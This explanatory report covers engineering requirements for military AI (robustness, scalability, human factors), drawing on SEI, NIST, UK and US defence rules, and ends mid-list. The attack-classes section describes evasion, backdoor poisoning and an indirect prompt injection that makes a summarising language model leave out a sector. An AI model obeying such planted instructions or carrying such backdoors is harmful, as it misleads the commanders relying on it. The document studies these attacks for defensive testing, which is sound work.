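# Engineering requirements for AI systems in defence: adversarial robustness, scalability and human factors

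## What an engineering requirement is and the three that concern defence AI

An engineering requirement is a stated property that a system must have, worded so that someone can check whether the system has it. Armed forces write requirements for ships, radios and software before they buy them, and they now also do so for systems that use machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of a programmer's rules. Three demands on such systems recur: they must keep working when an enemy tries to deceive or corrupt them (adversarial robustness), cope with the size and speed of military operations (scalability), and suit the people and organisations that use them (human factors). This grouping goes back to a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defence, from which the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University developed three "pillars".

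In a hypothetical example, a drone carries a camera and a vehicle detector. The detector is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It draws a box around each military vehicle in the video, and an analyst on the ground reviews the boxes and decides whether to pass each sighting on. The enemy then starts using paint, netting and panels to change how its vehicles look. The number of video feeds grows from four to 400. The analyst now has seconds for each sighting instead of minutes.

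### From a wish to a testable statement

The international standard on system life cycles describes a requirement as a statement that turns the user's view of a desired capability into a technical view of a solution. *System Requirement (glossary)*, an entry in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), reproduces that definition and the condition that the resulting requirements be measurable. NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement* covers wording, using "shall" for requirements, "will" for facts and "should" for goals. Each performance value needs a tolerance, and each statement expresses one thought and says what the product must do without specifying how.

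The checklist also lists untestable words, including "robust", "fast" and "user-friendly", which are everyday terms for the three demands on defence AI. Official language has the same weakness. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion card for the British defence ministry's project teams, relays the ministry's AI principles, which ask for systems that are sufficiently robust to perform as expected. Somebody still has to turn that principle into a requirement.

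"The detector shall be robust" lacks a task, conditions, a threat model (a statement of what the testers assume the attacker knows, wants and can change), a measure and a pass mark. With invented figures, a version that supplies them might read:

> In daylight, at a range of 1,000 to 2,000 metres, the detector shall find at least 90 per cent of the military trucks in view when an enemy who has a copy of the detector covers up to a tenth of each truck's visible surface with panels he designed to hide the truck.

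A tester can now fail the detector. A second requirement must cap false alerts, because a detector that draws a box around everything will find every truck. Another must set a pass mark for trucks without panels, because training a model to resist attack usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary images.

A scalability requirement can be written in the same way: the system shall process 400 feeds at once and deliver each alert within three seconds, with a detection rate no more than two percentage points below the rate for four feeds. Human factors requirements are harder to write. "The analyst shall check every alert" is an order to a person, and NASA classes sentences of that form as descriptions of operations, not requirements. A requirement on the system would be that it shall enable analysts with the standard training to judge 95 per cent of alerts correctly in ten seconds each. The test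 must include some wrong alerts, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias).

SEBoK's *System Verification* defines verification as comparing the finished product's properties with the expected ones, using tangible evidence. NASA's *Product Verification* lists four methods. Inspection is a visual check, for example that the drone carries the camera shown in the drawings. In a demonstration, someone operates the product to show that it can perform a basic function, such as letting an analyst dismiss an alert. Analysis predicts performance from a model or simulation, often before the product exists. A test uses the product under controlled conditions to collect detailed data, and takes the most resources. The truck requirement calls for a test that records where every truck stood.

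If the detector finds all 29 disguised trucks in a test, the testers can claim with about 95 per cent confidence that it meets a 90 per cent pass mark. A detector with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would find all 29 less than one time in twenty (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A pass mark of 99 per cent takes 299 trucks without a miss. Both figures assume independent trials, and 29 frames of the same parked truck count as little more than one trial. They also assume that the testers sample the conditions at random. An enemy instead looks for the panel that works best, so the testers need somebody on their own side to look for it too.

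### Why learned systems strain the method

An older scheme by Zave and Jackson, which *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies to machine learning, helps to locate the trouble. It separates the requirement R, which is what people want to hold in the world, from the specification S, which is what the machine must do, and from the domain assumptions D, which describe the environment independently of the machine. Engineers have to show that

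D, S ⊨ R

or in words, that R follows whenever D and S both hold. For the detector, R might be that the analyst learns of every truck in the valley. S would be that the software boxes every patch of image with certain features, and D that trucks in the valley have those features. Machine learning weakens both terms on the left.

Nobody writes S in full. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million numbers, and no engineer can list all the combinations that show a truck. *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this difficulty as a key reason why models lack robustness. Developers use training data in place of the full written specification. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a specification learned from data, so a system can misbehave even when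 its code is correct. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a US report on military software, points out that training sets the values of billions of parameters, and an auditor cannot tell from the code whether the trained model is safe or reliable.

The National Academies also note that a small change in a network's input can greatly change its output, a property called discontinuity. This undermines testing, because tests give results only at separate points. For a wing or a bridge, engineers can infer the results in between because the physics varies smoothly, so a beam that holds ten tonnes and twelve will also hold eleven. That inference is unreliable for a network, since a detector that finds a truck at 1,000 metres and at 1,200 may miss it at 1,100 because a shadow falls differently.

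D fails when the world stops resembling the training data, which engineers call distribution shift. For example, a detector trained on summer footage loses accuracy in snow, even without enemy interference. It may have learned to recognise trucks as dark shapes on pale roads, a correlation that held in the footage but doesn't define a truck. *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* (2019), an SEI position paper, warns that performance can then decline substantially and unpredictably. Retraining on snow is the obvious remedy, but it produces a new design, which has to be verified again because NASA's one-time verification holds only while the design stays the same.

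Engineers can still set requirements for a system with a learned component. *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* argues that although nobody designs the learned part to an upfront specification, engineers can know in advance which qualities they expect of the whole system and give each one a scale of measure. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) extends requirements to the data (sources, access rights, volume, freshness, quality) and sets numerical thresholds for properties such as accuracy, latency and robustness. For the detector, a data requirement could fix a minimum number of labelled images of each truck type in snow. This would make part of D explicit, and somebody could check it before the first flight.

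### The classes of attack

An enemy can break D on purpose, or tamper with the process that produces S. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and current in its March 2025 edition, sets out the field's vocabulary. The report sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong results or obtain private information. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the report adds misuse, where a user gets round the owner's restrictions on the system.

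Evasion attacks change a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The panels on the trucks are an evasion attack, and so is a pattern that makes the detector report a truck where there is none.

In a poisoning attack, the enemy tampers with the training data or the training process. Crude poisoning lowers performance across the board, and ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A backdoor is harder to detect. For example, the enemy might add pictures to a public image collection that show trucks with a certain painted mark, labelled "bus". A detector trained on them learns to classify marked trucks as buses. It still finds unmarked trucks as well as ever and passes its tests, so requiring a minimum average accuracy does not protect against this attack.

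In an extraction attack, the attacker tries to obtain information about a model or its training data. The attacker may reconstruct the model's design or parameters from its outputs, or find out whether a particular image was in the training set. An enemy could use the second method to learn which of its vehicles the other side has photographed.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive instructions and the material to work on through the same channel. In a direct attack the user types the malicious instruction, while in an indirect attack a third party hides it in material the model reads. The truck detector has no such channel. But if a headquarters uses a language model to combine the detector's alerts with captured documents, the enemy can plant an instruction in a document to leave one sector out of the summary. Vassilev and colleagues find that current defences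 do not stop every technique, and suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

To write a threat model, engineers choose from this catalogue and then specify how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can at most send it queries, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface that every customer has. For a military drone, white-box attacks may well be more practical, because the enemy lacks customer access but can shoot the drone down and take the model from the wreck. Even without a wreck, the enemy can test attacks on a detector from the open market, since inputs that fool one network often fool others that do a similar task.

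Threat models can also be wrong because they assume a more sophisticated attacker than the real one. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which 100 of the 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain were adversarial examples. The fraudsters had cropped, masked and blurred images, without using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. A truck requirement that covers computed patterns but not mud and tarpaulin would repeat the mistake.

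### What separates defence from civilian use

Banks and car makers also face many of these attacks, but an opponent in war has the resources of a state and adapts. Once he notices that a panel no longer protects his trucks, he tries another. Testers therefore have to use adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Test results also go out of date. *Measuring Robustness* asks developers to test again as the system changes or moves to a new context, and to give it a fallback for inputs it cannot handle, such as a safe mode or a referral to a human operator.

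Training data are scarce where they matter most. A car maker can record ordinary traffic every day, but there may be only a few dozen pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle, most of them from parades and none showing it camouflaged for battle. Jamming breaks the link between a drone and its base, so the detector has to run on board, on an edge device with little power. Scalability therefore includes working with less computing power as well as handling more feeds. It also overlaps with robustness, because some attacks in NIST's taxonomy increase a model's delay and energy use. Classified networks slow the repair of faults. If the footage of a failure is secret and the developers work on an open network, they cannot simply use it as training data.

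A requirement also has to reflect the consequences of failure. *Measuring Security*, another card in the British series, ties the necessary level of security to a system's use, its adversarial environment and the results of failure, which for weapons and surveillance include loss of life and escalation. It accepts that absolute security may be out of reach and calls for an acceptable level of risk, but again leaves others to set that level. In the drone example, a missed truck can kill the soldiers it drives towards, and a false alert can kill the passengers of a bus. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors, so the requirement has to limit each one separately.

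### Developmental and operational testing

Defence programmes test systems in two settings. In developmental testing, engineers check a system or its parts against the written requirements under controlled conditions, with instruments that help them trace each failure to its cause. In operational testing, typical users operate the complete system under realistic conditions. NASA makes nearly the same distinction between verification, which shows that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation, which shows that it does what the customer needs where it will be used.

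For the detector, a developmental test is a flight over a range where surveyors have logged the position of every truck. In the operational test, an ordinary unit's analysts work at their own terminals late in a shift, the link drops out, and a red team, a group with permission to attack the system, acts as the enemy. Testers then count the correct sightings that reached the commander in time. A detector can find the required 90 per cent on the range and the unit can still fail because alerts arrive faster than anyone can judge them. In that case the fault may lie in the requirement itself, which testing against the requirement would not have revealed.

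Evidence on defence AI comes from expert judgement, official rules, mathematics, computer experiments, physical trials, studies of operators, field exercises, combat records and audits. Few of these sources come close to an operational test. Researchers can run thousands of attacks in a computer experiment without involving any soldiers. Combat records cover real soldiers fighting a real enemy, but there is seldom anything to compare them with.

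## What expert workshops and panels recommended

Between 2019 and 2021, several groups of American specialists wrote advice on engineering AI for defence, based mainly on their own experience and published research. The SEI, a federally funded centre that works with the US Department of Defense, produced two sets of recommendations: the three pillars and a list of eleven practices.

### From a workshop to three pillars

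The 2019 workshop behind the three pillars of AI engineering was titled AI Engineering for Defense and National Security. In October 2020 the SEI announced that it would lead a national initiative to turn AI engineering into a discipline, funded and guided by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to the announcement, which AIwire carried as *Carnegie Mellon’s Software Engineering Institute to Lead National AI Engineering Initiative* (2020), developers often deployed AI in a hurry, and others then struggled to replicate, verify or validate it. Matt Gaston, who directed the SEI's Emerging Technology Center, said the goals were AI that is scalable, robust and secure, and human-centred. The SEI released a white paper on each of the three in mid-2021, as Edwards (2021) reported in *Carnegie Mellon’s SEI Unveils White Papers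 on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*.

Gaston's briefing *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* (2021), from November of that year, has three focus areas under each pillar.

| Pillar | Aim | Focus areas |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable AI | Match the size, speed and complexity of the mission | Managing data and models at scale; developing and deploying AI across an organisation; algorithms and infrastructure that scale |
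| Robust and secure AI | Work reliably under uncertainty or threat | Robust components and systems; design for the security problems of modern AI; testing, evaluation and analysis |
| Human-centred AI | Work with people and for them | Understanding the context of use and sensing changes in it; scoping and supporting human-machine teams; methods and mindsets for critical oversight |

Scalability here covers organisations as well as computers. For the truck detector of the previous section, the first focus area would mean tracking footage and detector versions from many drones, and the second would let another unit adopt the detector without repeating the engineering. The third includes shrinking the network so that it can run on board the drone. Gaston illustrated the range with OpenAI's 2018 estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months,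 and with the Black Hornet Nano, a reconnaissance drone that fits in a hand.

On security, he sorted attacks by whether the enemy makes a system learn the wrong thing (poisoning), do the wrong thing (evasion) or reveal the wrong thing (extraction).

*Human-Centered AI*, by two other SEI staff (Van Deusen and Dzombak, 2021), comes closest to giving the human-centred pillar a testable rule. It recommends that people be able to appeal, override and reverse any significant decision an AI system makes. An engineer can turn overriding and reversing into requirements, for example that the analyst shall be able to withdraw a sighting after passing it on. But nobody can reverse an air strike, so the rule also limits which decisions a designer may hand to the machine. Van Deusen and Dzombak do not state that limit, and they write that designers still need guidelines on how much oversight an ethical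 system requires.

Gaston credits the 2019 workshop in a single line. He does not say who took part or how they reached their conclusions, so readers cannot tell whether the pillars came from a vote, the organisers' summary or headings chosen in advance. He sets the pillars beside two other classifications. One, by the Partnership on AI and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts the causes of 74 AI incidents into failures of specification, robustness and assurance (people's ability to monitor and control the system in operation). The other, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists open problems in machine learning safety under headings that include robustness and monitoring. Neither classification has a heading for scale, so scalability has less outside support than the other two pillars. Scale may be missing because systems that cannot cope with their workload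 tend to stay in the laboratory, where they cause no incidents.

### Eleven practices and what they would require

The SEI's other list appeared in 2019 in *AI Engineering*, by Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya. Its eleven recommendations, addressed to decision makers, draw instead on their own work in software engineering, cybersecurity and applied AI. They did not sort the recommendations by the three demands, though most fit one better than the others.

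Four of the recommendations mainly serve robustness. Teams should guard the data against bias, tampering and changes in the environment, choose algorithms for their fit to the task, not their popularity, combine monitoring with countermeasures, and set checkpoints for recovery and tracing. For scalability, they should build from loosely coupled components and commit enough people, computing power and time for the system's whole life. Three recommendations concern people. Teams should use feedback from operators, design for ambiguous output, and treat ethics as part of the design. The remaining two apply to all three areas. Teams should first confirm that the problem needs AI, and they should include experts on the subject as well as on data.

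Much of this advice would suit any large software project. Horneman and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that an AI system is still a software system and that established principles apply. The recommendations on monitoring, checkpoints, loose coupling and design for uncertain output have the most engineering content, because learned components make each of these harder.

Continuous monitoring has to rely on indirect signs, because nobody has logged every truck in enemy territory as surveyors have on a test range. Suppose analysts normally dismiss 10 per cent of alerts as false, then dismiss 34 of the next 200, or 17 per cent. The standard deviation for a sample of that size is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), about 2.1 percentage points, so the new rate is 3.3 standard deviations above normal. Chance would seldom produce such a rise, but snow or decoys might. However, a truck that the detector misses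 produces no alert to dismiss, so the enemy's panels could work perfectly while the dismissal rate stayed at 10 per cent. To find missed trucks, somebody has to review a random sample of footage that triggered no alert, which takes analysts away from the alerts.

Horneman and colleagues also advise capturing users' feedback automatically, as far as possible, and retraining models on it. This can reduce robustness. An analyst who accepts wrong boxes out of automation bias trains the next version of the detector to draw more of them. Horneman and colleagues touch on this problem when they tell teams to allow for automation bias in users and managers. An enemy can also exploit retraining. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020) describes the "boiling frog" attack on programs that learn what normal network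 traffic looks like and keep training on live data. The attacker makes the traffic slightly more unusual each day, never enough to set off an alarm, until the program treats malicious traffic as normal. A sensible compromise would be to collect feedback automatically but have a person inspect it before it is used for training.

If bad data get through, the team needs to know what they affected. Checkpoints link each output to the model that produced it, and each model to its training data. For every truck alert, the record might hold the video frame, the time, the detector version, an identifier for its training set and the analyst's decision. If investigators discover that somebody planted mislabelled pictures in an image collection, they can find the detector versions trained on it and the alerts those versions sent, rather than having to distrust every alert. They can then return to the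 last clean version.

How much detail to record depends on how often the model changes. If updates are periodic, Horneman and colleagues consider it enough to record the dates each version was in use. If the model changes frequently or continually, the team must decide how to match each input with the exact version that processed it and how much data to keep. Storage then becomes a scalability problem, since 400 video feeds at an assumed five megabits per second produce about 21.6 terabytes a day. Keeping only the frames behind each alert would save most of that space but discard the frames in which the detector missed a truck.

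Loose coupling means that engineers can replace one component without redesigning its neighbours. In ordinary software, they usually achieve this by fixing the format in which components exchange data. Horneman and colleagues warn that boundaries erode faster in AI systems, because components also depend on each other through the data. For example, a tracking program might discard every box that the detector gives a confidence score below 0.6. If a new detector uses the same data format and finds trucks just as well but gives lower scores throughout, half the tracks could vanish even though every component still meets its own specification. The interface therefore has to define what a score means as well as its format, and testers have to retest the whole system after a replacement.

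What a score means is also central to the practice on uncertain output. Horneman and colleagues want designers to show users how uncertain and how reliable an output is. Gaston's briefing uses the technical term calibration for the property that a classifier's stated confidence matches the likelihood that it is right. If c is the confidence, perfect calibration means

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

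so that of 100 alerts with a score of 0.8, about 80 show real trucks. A calibrated score lets a unit decide rationally which alerts to pass on. Let p be the probability that an alert is a truck, M the cost of missing one and F the cost of a false alert. Passing it on pays when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M). A commander who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alert should therefore receive everything above 0.2. But suppose that in snow only five per cent of the alerts with a score of 0.2 are trucks. The same rule then sends him 19 false alerts for every real one at that score. Calibration that engineers measured on summer footage does not settle the matter, and Gaston accordingly calls for measures closer to the conditions of use.

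### What other expert bodies added

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it on AI and defence. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out the commission's advice on building AI systems for defence. Its development is better documented than that of the SEI's pillars. Horvitz, Young and colleagues consulted people from universities, civil society, industry and federal agencies. The commission published a first version in July 2020 and included an updated version in its final report, which all 15 commissioners approved. Several commissioners had careers in the industry that sells to the government, including Safra Catz of Oracle and Andy Jassy of Amazon.

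Horvitz and colleagues found that no official at the level of the defence secretary or the intelligence director had prescribed how to build AI systems that follow the government's own principles. They proposed their practices as a minimum. Official rules have since addressed part of this gap.

Their section on engineering is more specific than the SEI's list in several places. Developers should document where training data came from and why it was collected, the assumptions behind the tests, and which changes of setting require a new test. For the truck detector, a commander could learn from this record that the old test result no longer holds if the drone moves from desert to mountains. Developers should design the system's architecture to detect a failing component and switch to a safe mode. Threat models should cover both development and deployment, and teams should update them regularly.

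Horvitz and colleagues also warn that the audit records they and the SEI recommend can create a security risk. An interface that shows inspectors how a model reached its outputs can also give an enemy information that helps them attack the model. Engineers who add logging to meet a traceability requirement therefore need a security requirement for the logs.

The recommendations for red teams differ for deliberate attacks and accidental failures. To test against deliberate attacks, a team should attack the system persistently and inventively. To find accidental failures, testers should try the system under a thorough list of the conditions it will meet. Because few people have red-teaming skills, the commission suggested pooling them so that one group could serve many programmes across a military service.

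Shipp and colleagues wrote for a narrower working group on adversarial AI, drawn from the US defence department and intelligence agencies. They came from Army research centres, the National Security Agency, the military academy at West Point and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The group's founding members chose three topics: the overlap between trustworthiness and adversarial robustness, the security of whole AI systems, and the weaknesses of different types of model.

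They complained that research on defences concentrated on the trained model and neglected the pipeline that produces it, from data collection and feature selection to training and deployment. Most of the research also dealt with images and spam. Shipp and colleagues cited network security experiments in which most defences that worked well with images and spam had limited success at protecting computer networks. They found that researchers had not sufficiently investigated how to evaluate a model's security or which defences address which risks.

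Their remarks on measurement are the most useful for anyone writing requirements. Researchers can compare attacks only if they give each attacker the same budget, such as the share of training data the attacker may alter. An attack that needs one per cent of the images is far more worrying than one that needs ten per cent. A single example proves little, because training involves randomness and small changes to the procedure can make a successful attack fail. Some classes are also easier to attack than others, so testers should sample classes at random. Making a model mistake trucks for buses, for example, is little evidence that the attack would work on tanks. Shipp and colleagues add that a percentage may be the wrong measure where one rare success would be catastrophic.

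The Army's Armaments Center and the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university-led research network, have run yearly workshops since 2020 on AI for systems engineering and systems engineering for AI (AI4SE & SE4AI). According to SERC's *AI4SE 2020 Report* (2025), AI would automate routine engineering tasks, and engineers would need new methods for systems that contain AI. At the 2022 meeting, according to SERC's *AI4SE 2022 Report* (2025), participants repeatedly raised the reliability and security of data, and all four tracks dealt with the complexity of human-machine teaming. SERC's *AI4SE 2023 Report* (2025) relays a call for continuous testing and adaptation, and for attention to adversarial threats and counter-autonomy (defeating autonomous systems). The SEI also held a workshop with a federal interagency group in June 2023, and NITRD's *U.S. Leadership in Software Engineering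 & AI Engineering* (2024) presents the outcome as a statement of critical needs and priorities.

All these groups treat data as something to protect as well as collect. The SEI's specialists, the commission and the 2023 workshop agree that testing must continue once a system is in service. Horneman et al. and Horvitz et al. both want teams to ask early whether a task needs AI, a question vendors have little reason to raise.

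The groups' recommendations differ because their purposes did. Shipp and colleagues hardly mention operators, understandably for a group about attacks, so their three topics would not reveal a detector that overwhelms its analysts. Horneman and colleagues put the most emphasis on resources and replaceable parts. Only Horvitz and colleagues discuss how AI systems behave together when different teams, including allies' teams, built and tested them separately. For example, a route planner might send drones wherever the truck detector reports the most trucks, while the detector reports more trucks wherever more drones fly. The fleet could gather over one valley and leave the next unwatched, even though the planner and the detector each passed their own tests.

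### How much expert agreement proves

Specialists who have watched projects fail are well placed to name the causes, but they may not know whether a recommended practice prevents the failure or what resources it requires. Horneman and colleagues state that teams seriously underestimate the resources they need "nine out of ten times", but give no data for the figure. It may well be about right, but a programme manager could not use it to decide how much to add to a budget.

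Consulting more experts also cannot replace a controlled comparison. An engineer whose project succeeded with loosely coupled components does not know how it would have gone without them. To find out, researchers could give two teams the same detector with the same planted pictures in its training data, let only one team keep linked checkpoints, and time how long each takes to identify the affected alerts. None of the expert groups reports such a trial of its own recommendations. Shipp and colleagues do cite experiments for particular claims, such as the poor transfer of defences to network security, and those claims deserve more weight than the general advice.

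The agreement between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups were not independent. In mid-2020 the commission endorsed the joint effort of the SEI and the intelligence office, in the same set of recommendations in which it first published its key considerations. The SEI then cited the endorsement in its announcement as a sign of demand for the work, and Gaston's briefing later included the headings of the commission's chapter on confidence in AI.

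More than 250 people attended the sixth AI4SE workshop in September 2025, according to SERC's *6th AI4SE Workshop Takes Collaborative Approach to Assuring Transformation* (2025). Of these, 39 per cent came from academia, 38 per cent from industry, and 16 per cent, or about 40 people, from government and the military combined. Even if all 40 had operated an AI system in the field, they would have been a small minority in a discussion about what operators need.

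A more basic objection to the pillars is that they are too general to test. The aim to "operate reliably when faced with uncertainty or threat" is no easier to check than "the detector shall be robust", and a contractor could claim that almost any product meets it. The focus areas do not solve this problem, because they name fields of work rather than properties of a system.

The SEI's staff meant the white papers to set a research agenda, so it is fair that they contain no pass marks. Rachel Dzombak, who led the institute's work on AI engineering, told Edwards's readers that the papers "state the open questions we see in the field" and identify gaps. The institute's slides *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI* (2022) include the question of how people and AI systems learn that their context has shifted. SEI Webcasts (2022) described the pillars as the start of formalising the field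 and compared the effort with the institute's work on software engineering in the 1980s.

But Dzombak also said that teams who put the pillars in place from the start are more likely to build systems that achieve their mission. The research-agenda reply does not cover this claim about results. To support it, the SEI would have to show that projects that followed the pillars did better than similar projects that did not. That would require measures of success, which its own researchers doubted the field had. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) found that machine learning tests often relied on incomplete metrics and were isolated from the rest of development. It proposed six questions to guide a broader test strategy and called for more research across fields.

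## What official rules demand and what proof they accept

An expert panel can only advise, but a defence ministry can order its own staff to follow a rule and bind companies to it by contract. Britain and the United States have issued such rules for military AI. The rules differ in whom they bind and what evidence they accept, but hardly any set a pass mark.

How binding a Pentagon document is depends on its type. Instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to slides by CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is therefore advice. A memorandum can also have less force than an instruction. The Pentagon set out six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 memorandum, but when Congress's auditors surveyed officials on ten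 AI projects in 2026, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes the review's director, Alissa Czyz, who said of the memo that "it's not a department instruction".

### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The main British rule is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Part 1, version 1.1, November 2024). A 2025 ministry report describes it as the principal framework for adopting AI. It binds all ministry staff, from researchers to end users, whenever a defence requirement leads to the use of AI. It covers image recognition, reinforcement learning in command systems and language models in personnel work, but excludes search engines and low-risk office tools. Older systems need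 to comply only as far as possible. The directive applies to suppliers through their contracts, because project teams must require them to demonstrate their competence.

The directive uses "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. Its central technical term is the operational design domain, which means the conditions engineers designed the AI for. For the truck detector in the earlier sections, these might be daylight at 1,000 to 2,000 metres.

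On robustness, teams must show that the AI works across this domain, including at its edges, and that it behaves safely outside it. They must analyse reasonable threats, including misleading inputs and poisoned training data, and report every remaining known weakness to the risk owner. A team that buys a civilian autonomous system must identify how military conditions differ and test for any resulting loss of performance. The directive does not explicitly require teams to test the system by attacking it, and it only recommends reducing the openings for an attacker.

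Scalability has no heading of its own, and the nearest obligations concern changes of equipment and connections between systems. If a team demonstrates the detector on a desktop computer and then moves it to the drone's smaller processor, it must analyse and address the differences. It must also consider failures that spread from one system to another. No clause requires the team to show how many video feeds the detector can handle, although a project may set that as a performance target.

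The rules on human factors require more. Every project must follow a human-centred design process, involve users in testing (including after retraining) and write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria. The earlier example of analysts judging 95 per cent of alerts correctly in ten seconds each would meet that last rule. Teams must also analyse how to divide functions between the person and the machine, so that a human stays accountable for the effects.

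Teams must define performance targets and show that they meet them, with a level of confidence that matches the consequences of failure. The risk owner judges whether the evidence is adequate. Under the directive, a risk owner could accept a detector that only alerts an analyst if it finds 29 out of 29 disguised trucks, which supports a 90 per cent pass mark, but demand 299 out of 299 from software that guides a missile.

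It does offer a benchmark for systems that replace an existing method. Developers may argue that the AI is at least as good overall as what it replaces, so if analysts watching raw video find 82 per cent of trucks, a detector that finds 82 per cent could pass. This rule is measurable, but two methods with the same average can carry different risks. One detector running on 400 feeds makes the same mistake on all of them, whereas a hundred analysts make different mistakes. An enemy who finds a paint that fools the detector can therefore exploit that weakness on every feed at once.

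Teams can depart from requirements that a particular AI system cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. However, the ministry must not adopt AI where problems with assurance create too much risk, and staff must safely halt any system that is causing severe harm. Higher remaining risk requires more senior approval, in some cases from ministers. Part 2, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, so outsiders cannot check how teams arrive at their ratings. According to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, every major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. These appointments are evidence that the ministry is setting up the process, but not of how well any system works.

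When the ministry issued its directive, NATO had principles for responsible use but no testable requirements. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard. Until such a standard contains tests, allied projects have to take their pass criteria from national requirements.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) covers a much narrower field. It applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage targets an operator has selected. It excludes mines, unguided munitions and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The directive does not cover the truck detector if it only sends alerts to an analyst, but does if the same software guides a missile. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the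 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the directive binds the Pentagon but not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

On robustness, the directive requires weapons to work as intended in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. A test with one fixed set of camouflage panels would hardly satisfy that. On human factors, trained operators must be able to understand the interface and switch functions on and off, and the design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive gives no measure of "appropriate", so it does not settle whether ten seconds per target is enough. It also does not specify how many targets or feeds a system must handle, though it requires engagements to stay within limits of time and place.

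The accepted proof is rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing. According to a U.S. Department of Defense summary, a weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance "under realistic conditions". The 2012 version of the directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons function properly. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will function properly. But the directive does not state how much confidence is sufficient, and testers cannot apply the requirement until someone does.

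Senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary may waive either or both reviews in cases of urgent military need. A weapon's classification also affects how much scrutiny it receives. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observes that the armed forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous although they can operate fully autonomously. In such cases only doctrine and policy, not the software, keep the operator in control.

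On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That month Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text would still be the one to use.

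### The American manual for operational tests

The most detailed rules on evidence are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It binds every part of the department and covers both operational testing and live fire testing, which checks whether a system survives attack and has the intended effect on its target. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as the truck detector does. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it does not cover a language model that summarises the detector's alerts for a headquarters. Yet the problems that test plans must allow for include hallucinations, which are invented statements typical of language models.

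On robustness, live fire tests must include data poisoning, evasion, extraction and "interrogation", which means querying a system to draw out information. This is firmer than the British text, which requires teams to analyse such attacks. But the manual does not specify what the attacker knows or how much the attacker may change, so it does not set the equal attack budgets that Shipp and colleagues asked for. A tester could try one weak panel and claim to have included evasion.

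The manual has several provisions on scale. Testers must measure response time and how much work the system can handle, and consider the effects of compressing a model to fit another platform. If a system contains several models, the plan must cover each model and their combined result. Testers must also take into account that retraining on the same data can produce a different model each time.

On human factors, testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. Each test strategy needs a plan for judging the human-machine team. This matters because technical scores may not correspond directly to operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

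The manual's strictest provision is its separation of test data. It distinguishes four sets:

- Training data teach the model, and nobody may use them to evaluate operational performance.
- Validation data come from the same population and help developers to adjust the training.
- Test data measure the finished model, and developers and testers share them.
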